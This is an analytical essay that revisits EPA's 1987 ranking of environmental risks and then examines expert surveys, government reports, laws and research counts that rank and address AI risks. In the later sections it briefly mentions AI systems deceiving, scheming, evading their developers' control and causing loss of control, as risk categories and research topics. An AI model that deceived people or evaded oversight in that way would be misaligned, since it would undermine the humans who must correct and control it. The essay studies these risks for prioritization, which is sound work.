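Fine particles, or PM2.5, measure 2.5 micrometers across or less, small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. In 1987, EPA staff included them in criteria air pollutants, a category they ranked high for non-cancer health effects. According to EPA's appendix on those effects, the high rank depended mostly on ozone and acid aerosols. The group thought acid aerosols might raise death rates. These aerosols are fine particles, formed largely from sulfur in power plant smoke, so the staff had noticed part of the problem. But they did not estimate deaths, and they ranked eight other problems high as well.

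Some studies had already found more deaths in places with dirtier air, but critics objected that they had not directly controlled for smoking. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), usually called the Harvard Six Cities Study, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and adjusted for smoking and other risks. The adjusted death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 47 percent. Deaths were most strongly associated with fine particles, including sulfates.

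Other differences between the cities could still explain some of the gap, as noted in the study. Even so, the link appeared at much lower pollution levels than scientists had expected, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* (2024).

The study also linked air pollution to lung cancer. The 1987 cancer group had said that criteria pollutants, which it ranked 22nd, would move to a higher category if anyone showed that they caused cancer. By that rule, that ranking now looks too low, although the group had counted carcinogenic particles elsewhere.

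*Changes in PM2.5-Attributable Mortality in the US by Sector, 2002−2019*, by Bekbulat, Unal and colleagues, estimates that particle pollution from human activity caused 197,000 deaths in 2002 and 96,000 in 2019. The paper uses emissions to model how much particle pollution people breathe, then combines this exposure with local populations, local death rates, and a finding from a review of earlier studies that each extra 10 micrograms per cubic meter raises the death rate by 9.5 percent. Average exposure to particles from human activity fell from 9.6 micrograms per cubic meter in 2002 to 4.5 in 2019. At the 2019 level, death rates would be about 4 percent higher than in air without those particles.

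The totals depend heavily on the 9.5 percent figure. With risk figures from other studies, the 2019 estimate ranges from 52,000 to 139,000 deaths. *Comprehensive insights into the disease burden linked to air pollution exposure*, which counts only six diseases, gives 57,147 deaths for 2020. But even the lowest of these estimates exceeds 45,000, the top of EPA's current range for radon.

This also casts doubt on the state and regional projects. Konisky's tally of 39 health rankings put indoor air pollution first and outdoor air pollution second. If the participants had ranked by deaths and known what later studies would show about particles, they would probably have reversed the order. The Science Advisory Board's 1990 list has held up better because it included both as high risks without ranking one above the other.

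Deaths from particles have fallen since 2002 mostly because the air is cleaner. Deaths from electricity generation fell by 88 percent and those from transportation by 61 percent. Bekbulat and colleagues estimate that another million people would have died between 2002 and 2019 if emissions had stayed at their 2002 level. Emissions had been falling before 2002 too, so particles were presumably killing well over 100,000 people a year in 1987. The staff's highest estimate for radon was 20,000 cancers. They correctly called both problems serious, but they gave no number for particles, which were the larger problem by several times.

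EPA may soon make less use of figures like these. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution. Its analysis of a new limit would include the cost to industry but no dollar value for the lives saved.

### Indoor radon

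EPA (2014) estimates that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year, with a range of 8,000 to 45,000. The agency calculated this in 2003. Its previous estimate was 14,000, with a range of 7,000 to 30,000. The current best estimate is just above the top of the 1987 range.

The two estimates were made differently, so the change between them does not show that houses became more dangerous. They draw on different expert reports on radiation, BEIR IV and BEIR VI. EPA also modified the BEIR VI method by counting every lung cancer death caused by radon, even if the person would otherwise have died of lung cancer later, and by using more detailed data on smoking and more recent data on death rates.

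The agreement with the 1987 estimate is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent. Both extrapolate mainly from studies of miners, so an error in that extrapolation would affect both.

Smoking also complicates the figure. EPA's *What about the NPR Story on Radon?* still uses 21,000 and says about 3,000 of the dead are non-smokers. The other roughly 18,000 deaths involve both radon and tobacco, and removing either cause would prevent many of them. EPA attributes them all to radon, which is reasonable for a list of environmental problems, but a list that also included smoking would count them twice. Because fewer Americans smoke now than in 2003, the toll may now be lower than 21,000.

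### Hazardous waste sites

The 1987 estimate for abandoned waste sites came from 35 sites whose documents were easy to get. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, used a much better sample of 150 sites on the Superfund priority list where EPA had chosen a cleanup in 1991 or 1992. They estimated how many cancers each site would cause over 30 years if nobody cleaned it up, based on EPA's chemical measurements, the spread of the contamination, groundwater use and the number of people living nearby.

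The 150 sites had a total of 731 expected cancer cases, 652 of them at a Westinghouse property in Sunnyvale, California, contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. Only ten sites had at least one expected case. The median cleanup would prevent 0.017 cases, at a cost of $384 million per case prevented under EPA's cautious assumptions about exposure. With average concentrations, a ten-year delay before cancers appear and discounting at 3 percent a year, the median cost per case rises to $6.4 billion.

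If all 1,800 priority sites that EPA expected in 1987 were like the sample, they would cause about 290 cancers a year. For a rough comparison, priority sites accounted for about 31 percent of the people exposed in the 1987 calculation, and that share of its estimated cancers is roughly 320 a year. The two numbers are close only because the sample includes Sunnyvale. Without it, the later figure would be about 32. So the 1987 staff probably overestimated the danger at a typical site, and they certainly didn't rank waste sites too low by placing them below radon.

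Sunnyvale also shows why the program's average cost is a poor guide to what to cut. Among the sites with cleanups costing over $5 million, EPA could have cleaned up only those that cost less than $5 million per cancer prevented. It would have spent about 3 percent of the money ($72 million of $2.2 billion) and still prevented 96 percent of the cancers (704 of 731). This comparison counts only cancer prevention as a benefit.

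Superfund's earlier work, the short-term removal of waste that posed an immediate danger, may have been better value. By 1989 EPA had carried out over 3,000 of these removals, at an average cost of about $500,000. Viscusi and Hamilton's figures cover only the long-term cleanups. If the removals had already dealt with the worst hazards, a low remaining risk at these sites would partly reflect the program's success. Morgenstern did not allow for this possibility when he discussed waste.

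A more serious objection is that most of this evidence concerns cancer. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes Viscusi and Hamilton's book *Calculating Risks* on this ground, noting that the main worry at old mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, is often lead's effect on the nervous system. The 1997 article did consider other illnesses. It estimated that 113,000 people living within a mile of the sites were exposed to at least one chemical above the level considered safe, but it did not estimate how many would become ill or how badly.

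Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011), in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, looked for one such illness directly. They studied births between 1989 and 2003 to mothers living within five kilometers of a Superfund site in five large states. They compared the change in birth outcomes after a cleanup among mothers within two kilometers of the site with the change among those two to five kilometers away. Simply comparing births near a site with births farther away would be misleading, because poorer families may live closer to waste sites and have less healthy babies for other reasons.

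Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 in every 1,000 babies born near a site have a birth defect before the cleanup and 10 in 1,000 afterwards. If the rate farther away stays at 10, the cleanup gets credit for preventing two birth defects per 1,000 births. If the rate farther away also falls by two, the cleanup gets no credit, because something else probably lowered the rate in both areas.

Currie and colleagues found that living near a site before its cleanup was associated with a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects. In the 1980s, residents of the Santa Clara Valley feared birth defects from a leaking solvent tank, and EPA's analysts could not tell them whether their fear was justified.

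The finding weakens the 1987 staff's *low* rank for waste sites on non-cancer health. The staff had no data on any particular chemical, and ranked the sites low because they reasoned that people's exposure was usually small compared with levels of concern. Their work covered birth defects, but they had no way to measure them. Later critics of Superfund who cited only the cost per cancer left birth defects out altogether.

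Whether waste sites belong in a higher band depends on the number of babies affected, not just the percentage. If 100,000 babies a year were born near uncleaned sites, the invented rate above would mean 200 extra birth defects a year. That is far fewer than the deaths from radon, but each defect could cause lifelong disability, and counting them would make many cleanups look much less wasteful.

House prices may be a broader test of a cleanup's benefits, but they are an incomplete one. Buyers should pay more for a home when a nearby hazard disappears, but Duke University's *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites* explains that a study using the median price in each census tract can easily miss the benefit. A tract may be several kilometers across, while the harm from a site often reaches only its closest neighbors. Prices also cannot reflect a risk of birth defects that buyers don't know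 about.

### Smoke, climate and chemicals nobody had studied

Wildfire smoke, like the loss of species, was not an item on the 1987 list, although the list did cover the particles in it. OPB's *Study ties particle pollution from wildfire smoke to 24,100 US deaths* (2026) reports an estimate of 24,100 deaths a year from long-term exposure between 2006 and 2020. Bekbulat and colleagues left wildfires out of their model, so their 96,000 deaths do not include these.

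The estimate comes from *Wildfire smoke PM2.5 and mortality rate in the contiguous United States* (2026), which compares death rates between places, whereas the Six Cities researchers compared individuals. Other differences between places can more easily produce a false link between smoke and deaths. As a check, the researchers looked at deaths from falls and transport accidents, on which smoke should have little effect, and found no increase in either. Michael Jerrett, an environmental health specialist who was not involved, told OPB that the estimates were reasonable but that scientists needed more studies with different designs.

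Smoke also shows a gap in how the staff treated global warming. The ecology group ranked it in the top category with ozone depletion, at a time when the public ranked it last of 15 environmental risks. The cancer group put it in the bottom category, for problems with no identified risk, because it knew of no way that warming could cause cancer. The non-cancer group considered it mostly an ecological problem and left it unranked. Hotter, drier weather makes large fires more likely, so a health ranking of global warming should probably count some of the deaths from smoke. But forests also burned before the climate warmed, so the total of 24,100 does not measure how many deaths warming has added.

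The ozone depletion forecast cannot be checked this way. EPA's cancer appendix projects 10,000 additional skin cancer deaths a year by 2100, but countries have since phased out most of the chemicals responsible. If those deaths never happen, the forecast may still have been a fair estimate of what would have followed without the phase-out.

The list had no item for PFAS, the long-lasting industrial chemicals that EPA made a priority for 2026 and 2027, but several of its categories, including drinking water and consumer products, were broad enough to include them. The non-cancer group ranked both of those categories high based on other substances. For drinking water, it thought that the substances it had studied, such as lead and nitrates, made up between 30 and 100 percent of the problem. For consumer products, it looked at formaldehyde and two solvents.

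EPA's staff relied on existing data, so they could not single out a chemical that the agency's programs had not yet studied. A high rank for drinking water therefore gave nobody a reason to test it for PFAS. The staff did suspect such chemicals existed. The non-cancer group wrote that it was probably seeing only "the tip of the iceberg" in consumer products, food residues and toxic air pollutants.

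## How have experts ranked the risks of AI?

In 1987 EPA's staff could draw on evidence such as studies of miners and records of contaminated wells for at least some of the problems they ranked. People who rank the risks of artificial intelligence have much less evidence, because many of the harms they worry about have not happened yet. The closest counterpart to EPA's project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), therefore relies almost entirely on expert opinion. It used a Delphi study to ask 272 experts about 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

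### How the survey worked

The core team of five came from MIT and the University of Queensland. They took their list from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. The categories range from fraud and loss of privacy to *misalignment*, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

The team recruited experts by emailing people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asking participants to nominate colleagues, contacting professional networks, and posting a form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people invited by the first two routes, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance.

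The 272 experts came from 37 countries, but 79 percent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 45 percent of those who named a type of employer worked at universities, 5 percent for governments and 4 percent at companies building the most advanced AI. EPA's participants in 1987 were mostly managers with programs to protect, whereas few of these experts had a budget at stake. Researchers also have some interest, though, in having the risks they study seen as important.

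The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the participants saw charts of the group's answers along with anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. Of the participants, 214 finished all three rounds.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how bad he or she expected the harm to be by late 2030. Each expert did this for two scenarios:

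- *Business as usual*: governments and companies continue what they now do but add no new measures against AI risks. This is close to EPA's residual risk.
- *Pragmatic mitigations*: they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept this description short on purpose, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

The team then numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and took an average weighted by the points each level received. For example, if an expert gave the five levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points, the severity score would be 3.5.

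### The results

These are the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or a race to release AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
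| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals cover only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. Even without that added uncertainty, all five intervals overlap and the severity scores are almost identical, so the survey can't establish which of the five is worst.

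The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, which may mean the experts thought governments and companies could slow the race if they tried. But the largest risks also had the most room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two explanations. In their comments, participants often attributed the remaining risks to economic forces. One argued that the companies developing AI are the best placed to capture its benefits.

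Adding these percentages together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent, that chance would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. The team did not ask for a combined probability and thinks the risks are probably correlated.

The order changed when all 272 experts were asked to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (both 21.6). Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth by concern.

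One participant's comments suggest a reason for the difference. This expert deliberately passed over risks that governments and companies could probably fix soon, and chose overreliance because it develops slowly and would be very hard to reverse. The severity scale mostly measures the size of a harm and gives little weight to its duration, which the SAB had wanted to weight heavily in 1990. The two questions also had different respondents, because only people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity.

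The experts also judged who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. EPA's staff had set aside the question of responsibility. It is a useful question, but the experts understood "responsible" in different ways. One objected that holding regulators responsible for AI-enabled fraud was like holding judges responsible for crime.

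### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including harm to infrastructure, privacy and civil rights. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
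| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

An outcome could count as catastrophic for any one of the ten kinds of harm, and the experts did not say which they had in mind, so the 21 percent chance of catastrophe should not be read as the chance of a million deaths.

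The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. The "substantial" level starts at one casualty or $1 million, while the "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death. Reilly expected the United States to spend more than $100 billion on pollution control in 2000 alone.

One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Others appear to have read the threshold as a total over five years, or $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks had already passed it. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The change left no level for a loss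 of, say, $50 billion.

It was also unclear what the experts should compare AI with. One expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The survey could count all of those deaths, or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance doesn't cover, the formula may have caused few extra deaths. The same doubt applies to fraud, since criminals would have stolen some of the money even without AI.

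Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They cite dam safety guidelines as examples, where the main concern is people drowning. The comparison is fair when the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much weaker when it is a loss of income spread over the whole world.

Averaging the levels can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a second expert gives the five levels 0, 5, 45, 45 and 5 points. The severity score is again 3.5, but the chance of catastrophe is only 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the expert in the earlier example. If every outcome is financial and costs the minimum for its level, the first expert expects a loss of about $20 billion and the second about $5 billion. The scores match because the average counts the step from severe to catastrophic the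 same as the step from negligible to minor. For anyone concerned mainly with the worst outcomes, the chance of catastrophe is a better guide than the severity score. Competitive dynamics ties for first place on the severity score but ranks below power centralization on the chance of catastrophe.

EPA avoided this difficulty in 1987 by keeping its four types of harm separate, so it had no overall ranking. The Delphi study produced one by converting deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy to a common scale, though the team itself considers the conversion imprecise.

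### Overlapping risks and different raters

The list of AI risks has some of the same faults as EPA's, including overlapping categories. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks.

This list mixes harms with their causes, just as the 1987 list mixed pollutants with their sources. Competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency cause harm mostly through other items on the list. Participants counted such harms differently, so the ranking of these items depends partly on the raters' methods. One participant gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, while another rated lack of transparency low because its harms belonged under other headings. A third counted deaths in crashes involving self-driving features under "devaluation of human effort".

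This ranking also depends on how risks are split or merged. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality were separate items in the question about top concerns. If the survey had combined them, between 22.1 and 43.7 percent of experts would have chosen the new item, depending on how many had picked both. The combined item could easily have ranked first, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

A more serious weakness is that each risk had a different set of raters. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. EPA's 1987 exercise did not have this weakness, because each work group compared all the problems for its type of harm.

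People who specialize in a risk may have chosen it because they already thought it serious. If that tendency is stronger in some fields than in others, it will change the ranking of the risks as well as the size of the estimates. A few raters can also shift the average of a small panel. If seven of the 34 raters for environmental harm had each given a figure ten percentage points lower, the average with mitigations would have dropped from 12 percent to about 10.

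"AI welfare", the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, hardly fitted the survey because the severity scale covered no harm to AI systems. The team told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings as a sign that it doesn't matter. The 1987 cancer group had a similar problem with global warming, which was at the bottom of a ranking that could not measure most of its effects.

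Like EPA's staff, the team did not ask how tractable each risk was or what it would cost to reduce. The difference between the two scenarios is a rough clue to tractability, but nobody can use it to estimate the harm prevented per dollar without knowing which policies the experts had in mind. The team acknowledges that its ranking of risks is not a ranking of priorities.

### Why forecasters give lower numbers

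Experts on AI risk aren't necessarily good at estimating probabilities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap was especially wide for long-term threats from AI. The two groups spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but barely changed their forecasts.

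The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned people to find out why people disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists nine superforecasters among the 11 skeptics, so whether a panel is worried about AI can depend largely on whether its members are specialists or forecasters.

Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The experts in their own Delphi study gave a figure for dangerous capabilities that is at least 60 times higher. Much of this gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe, because the tournaments required about 800 million deaths and the Delphi study required a million deaths or $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that standard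 is loose enough to count 2 percent and 20 percent as agreeing.

There are reasons to doubt both groups. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and they made these forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT. The specialists in the Delphi study had seen much more of what AI could do, but nobody had checked their record at prediction.

If the specialists exaggerated every risk equally, for example by giving five times the true probability, their ranking would be the same. But equal exaggeration is unlikely, because in the tournament they were more pessimistic about some threats than others.

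Events by late 2030 will at least provide a rough test of the Delphi figures. With 18 risks at 10 percent or more and the other six at 5 percent or more, the expected number of catastrophes by then is at least 2.1. This holds even if the risks are linked, though links make it more likely that there will be either none or many. But whoever judges the outcome will need a clearer rule than the participants had for deciding how much financial damage to blame on AI.

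### AI beside other global hazards

An official comparison of AI with other dangers came earlier. Throughout the 1990s, Congress failed to pass a law requiring EPA to rank its problems, but in 2022 it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must report on global catastrophic risk within a year of the act, and then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The law requires such estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". It does not require a ranking, but the estimates could supply most of the information needed for one.

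The department gave the work to RAND, a research organization. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with five other hazards. Henry Willis, the lead author, had earlier helped test the Carnegie Mellon procedure for ranking risks, but this report did not rank the hazards or give a probability for AI. The table summarizes its main findings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
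|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modeling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure; natural pandemics will increase | Strong for natural pandemics, little for accidents or engineered germs |
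| Asteroid or comet | Country-sized damage about every 100,000 years; global damage about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | About every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weak on when, where and their global effects |

Willis and colleagues considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of "human capability", which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. They thought deaths alone were too narrow a measure, because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt. They did not combine the kinds of harm into one score.

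They gave two reasons for not relying on probabilities. First, there was too little evidence about new risks such as AI, and formal surveys of experts would probably not make up for the lack. Second, the six hazards arise so differently that comparing them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

Saeri and colleagues later collected experts' estimates of AI risk, an approach the RAND team had doubted would work. Those estimates differed enough from the forecasters' to support RAND's caution about any exact figure. But officials still have to divide money between AI and pandemics, and without some estimate of likelihood they will rely on unstated guesses. Publishing a range, as RAND did for nuclear war, would have shown readers how much experts disagree about AI.

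A ranking of the six hazards would also have counted some harm twice. According to the RAND team, one of the main dangers of AI is that it could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse. An engineered pandemic that began with help from an AI system would count under both AI and pandemics.

Unlike the Delphi study and EPA's 1987 rankings, the RAND assessment lists possible remedies for each hazard. For AI these include pausing development until safety protocols are in place, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to withdraw a system that causes harm. The team suggested nothing for recovering from an AI catastrophe because they considered its form too uncertain. They found no credible way to prevent a supervolcano eruption, but suggested warnings, evacuation and recovery plans.

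The list does not show which remedies work best or what they cost. RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar later examined part of that question in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), using a Delphi study in which 24 US experts assessed legal and policy measures instead of risks.

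## Does work on AI safety follow the ranked risks?

Work on AI safety only partly follows the ranked risks. Lawmakers and AI companies give a good deal of attention to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, which the experts in the Delphi study ranked at the top. They give very little to the concentration of power, which the experts ranked fourth. Research is harder to judge because most papers study a technique rather than a particular risk.

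In 1987, EPA's staff could compare their ranking with the programs of a single agency. The comparison is harder for AI safety because nobody is in charge of it, and "effort" can mean the laws that governments write, the safety policies that companies adopt, the papers that researchers publish, or the money behind any of these. Money would be the closest equivalent to EPA's budget, but how it is divided among the risks is unknown. Dividing it would be hard even with full accounts, because a single grant for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might help against deception, bias and unreliable answers.

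### What federal documents cover

The closest equivalent to EPA's comparison is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026). They used the list of 24 risks from the Delphi study, which several of them had also worked on. They collected 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including executive orders, agency guidance and bills that never passed. A language model scored each document on each risk, giving 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for a clear description of measures against the risk.

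Security weaknesses in AI systems came up most often, in 332 documents (49 percent). Governance failure, unreliable systems and competitive dynamics each appeared in more than 250. Power centralization appeared in 21 documents, risks from AI systems interacting with each other in nine, and AI welfare in none.

No risk received detailed treatment in even half of the documents that mentioned it. Competitive dynamics appeared in 251 documents, but only 41 described measures against them. Environmental harm, which the Delphi experts expected to remain a serious risk even with mitigations, appeared in 38 documents, and only two described measures against it.

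These counts are a crude measure of effort. A presidential order counts the same as a section of a flood-forecasting law that lists AI as a possible research topic for a fellowship program. The collection also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as fraud laws, which cover stealing money with a cloned voice. The classifications come from the same project as the *MIT AI Governance Map*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which made the map, calls its patterns indicative and is still validating the method.

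Hung and colleagues also seem to have mixed up two labels in their appendix. The description of weapons and cyberattacks appears under the label for fraud, and vice versa. The number of documents that mention weapons and cyberattacks is 112 if the labels are right and 160 if the descriptions are right. The descriptions are more likely to be right, because the Delphi study used the same numbered list and gives fraud the number that Hung and colleagues give to weapons.

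This matters for one of their main examples, the finance sector. They compared how vulnerable experts thought each sector was with how often documents on a risk mentioned that sector, and finance had the largest gap. Experts typically called it "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 percent of the documents in any broad group of risks mentioned it. The most striking figure was for fraud, where only 20 percent of the documents mentioned finance. If the labels are swapped, that 20 percent describes documents about weapons and cyberattacks, which one would expect to mention banks less often.

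The method also makes gaps look large. Hung and colleagues convert each vulnerability rating from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1, then subtract the share of documents that mention the sector. A sector with a rating of 5 that appears in 20 percent of the documents on a risk gets

(5 − 1) ÷ 4 − 0.20 = 0.80

This would reach zero only if every document on the risk mentioned that sector. They acknowledge that the two quantities aren't really comparable and say the scores should only be used to rank sectors. Finance and health care had the largest gaps once detail was also counted, but even their ranking needs care because general laws already regulate both heavily.

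### Which harms trigger a duty to act

A few newer laws and codes are more specific about the harms they are meant to prevent. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act targets similar large-scale harms. The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

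Company policies are similar. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports that the safety frameworks of leading developers converge on the same weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Each framework sets capability thresholds and the steps the company must take if a model reaches one. Most have no such threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions are the framework of the chipmaker NVIDIA, under which "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a review by an ethics committee, and that of the developer Cohere, which covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory results.

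Silva sees the omission as evidence of whose suffering the field takes seriously. There may also be a practical reason. A company can test before release whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. Whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends partly on how employers use it, so a single threshold before release would catch less. Even so, the NVIDIA and Cohere policies suggest that a company could set a threshold for results after release.

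Few of these commitments are enforceable. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores laws and company policies against categories of risk and finds provisions backed by enforcement in only 2 percent of the combinations. Nearly all of those are in two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The post also gives a reason why company policies leave out the concentration of power: "No company is going to write binding provisions about its own market concentration." This seems right, so the gap is unlikely to close unless governments act.

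### What researchers study

Silva's main evidence is a count of research papers. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by main focus. It classed 2,182 as AI safety, which Silva defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It classed 4,226 as AI ethics, meaning work on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

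Fairness and discrimination accounted for 1,778 papers, not far short of the total for safety. Privacy had 949. Within safety, 72 percent of the papers were on interpretability, on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or on alignment training. Only 28 papers were mainly about four topics closely tied to catastrophe:

- 14 on scheming and deception
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities
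- two on control, or how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm
- one on biological risk

Silva concludes that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. But the figure of 28 greatly understates the effort. The model assigned each paper a single main topic, so a paper on detecting lies by looking inside a model would probably count as interpretability. Many of the 761 interpretability papers could help with deception, though many others probably have nothing to do with it. The count also leaves out the reports that companies publish alongside new models, which often describe tests for dangerous capabilities.

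The sorting was fairly reliable. When Silva ran a second model on samples of the papers, the two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper for closer study. One of the paper's authors then checked 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 73 percent. But Silva had to choose where to draw the boundary between the two fields. Under Silva's definitions, most work on social bias in language models counts as ethics, which partly explains the finding that safety researchers rarely study bias. Silva acknowledges this and relies more on measures that don't depend on the boundary. For example, only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race at all.

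Companies and universities choose different topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while universities produced almost all the research on ethics and bias.

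They also searched all the papers for work on the problems AI causes once people are using it. They divided credit for joint papers among institutions, so the totals below are smaller.

| Topic | University papers (of 3,578) | Company papers (of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Financial uses | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behavior | 16 | 6 |

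Together with three smaller topics, these made up 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by the companies, but the difference is small, and the companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to errors as the universities did. The universities did publish proportionally more on misinformation, at 1.5 percent of their papers against 0.5 percent.

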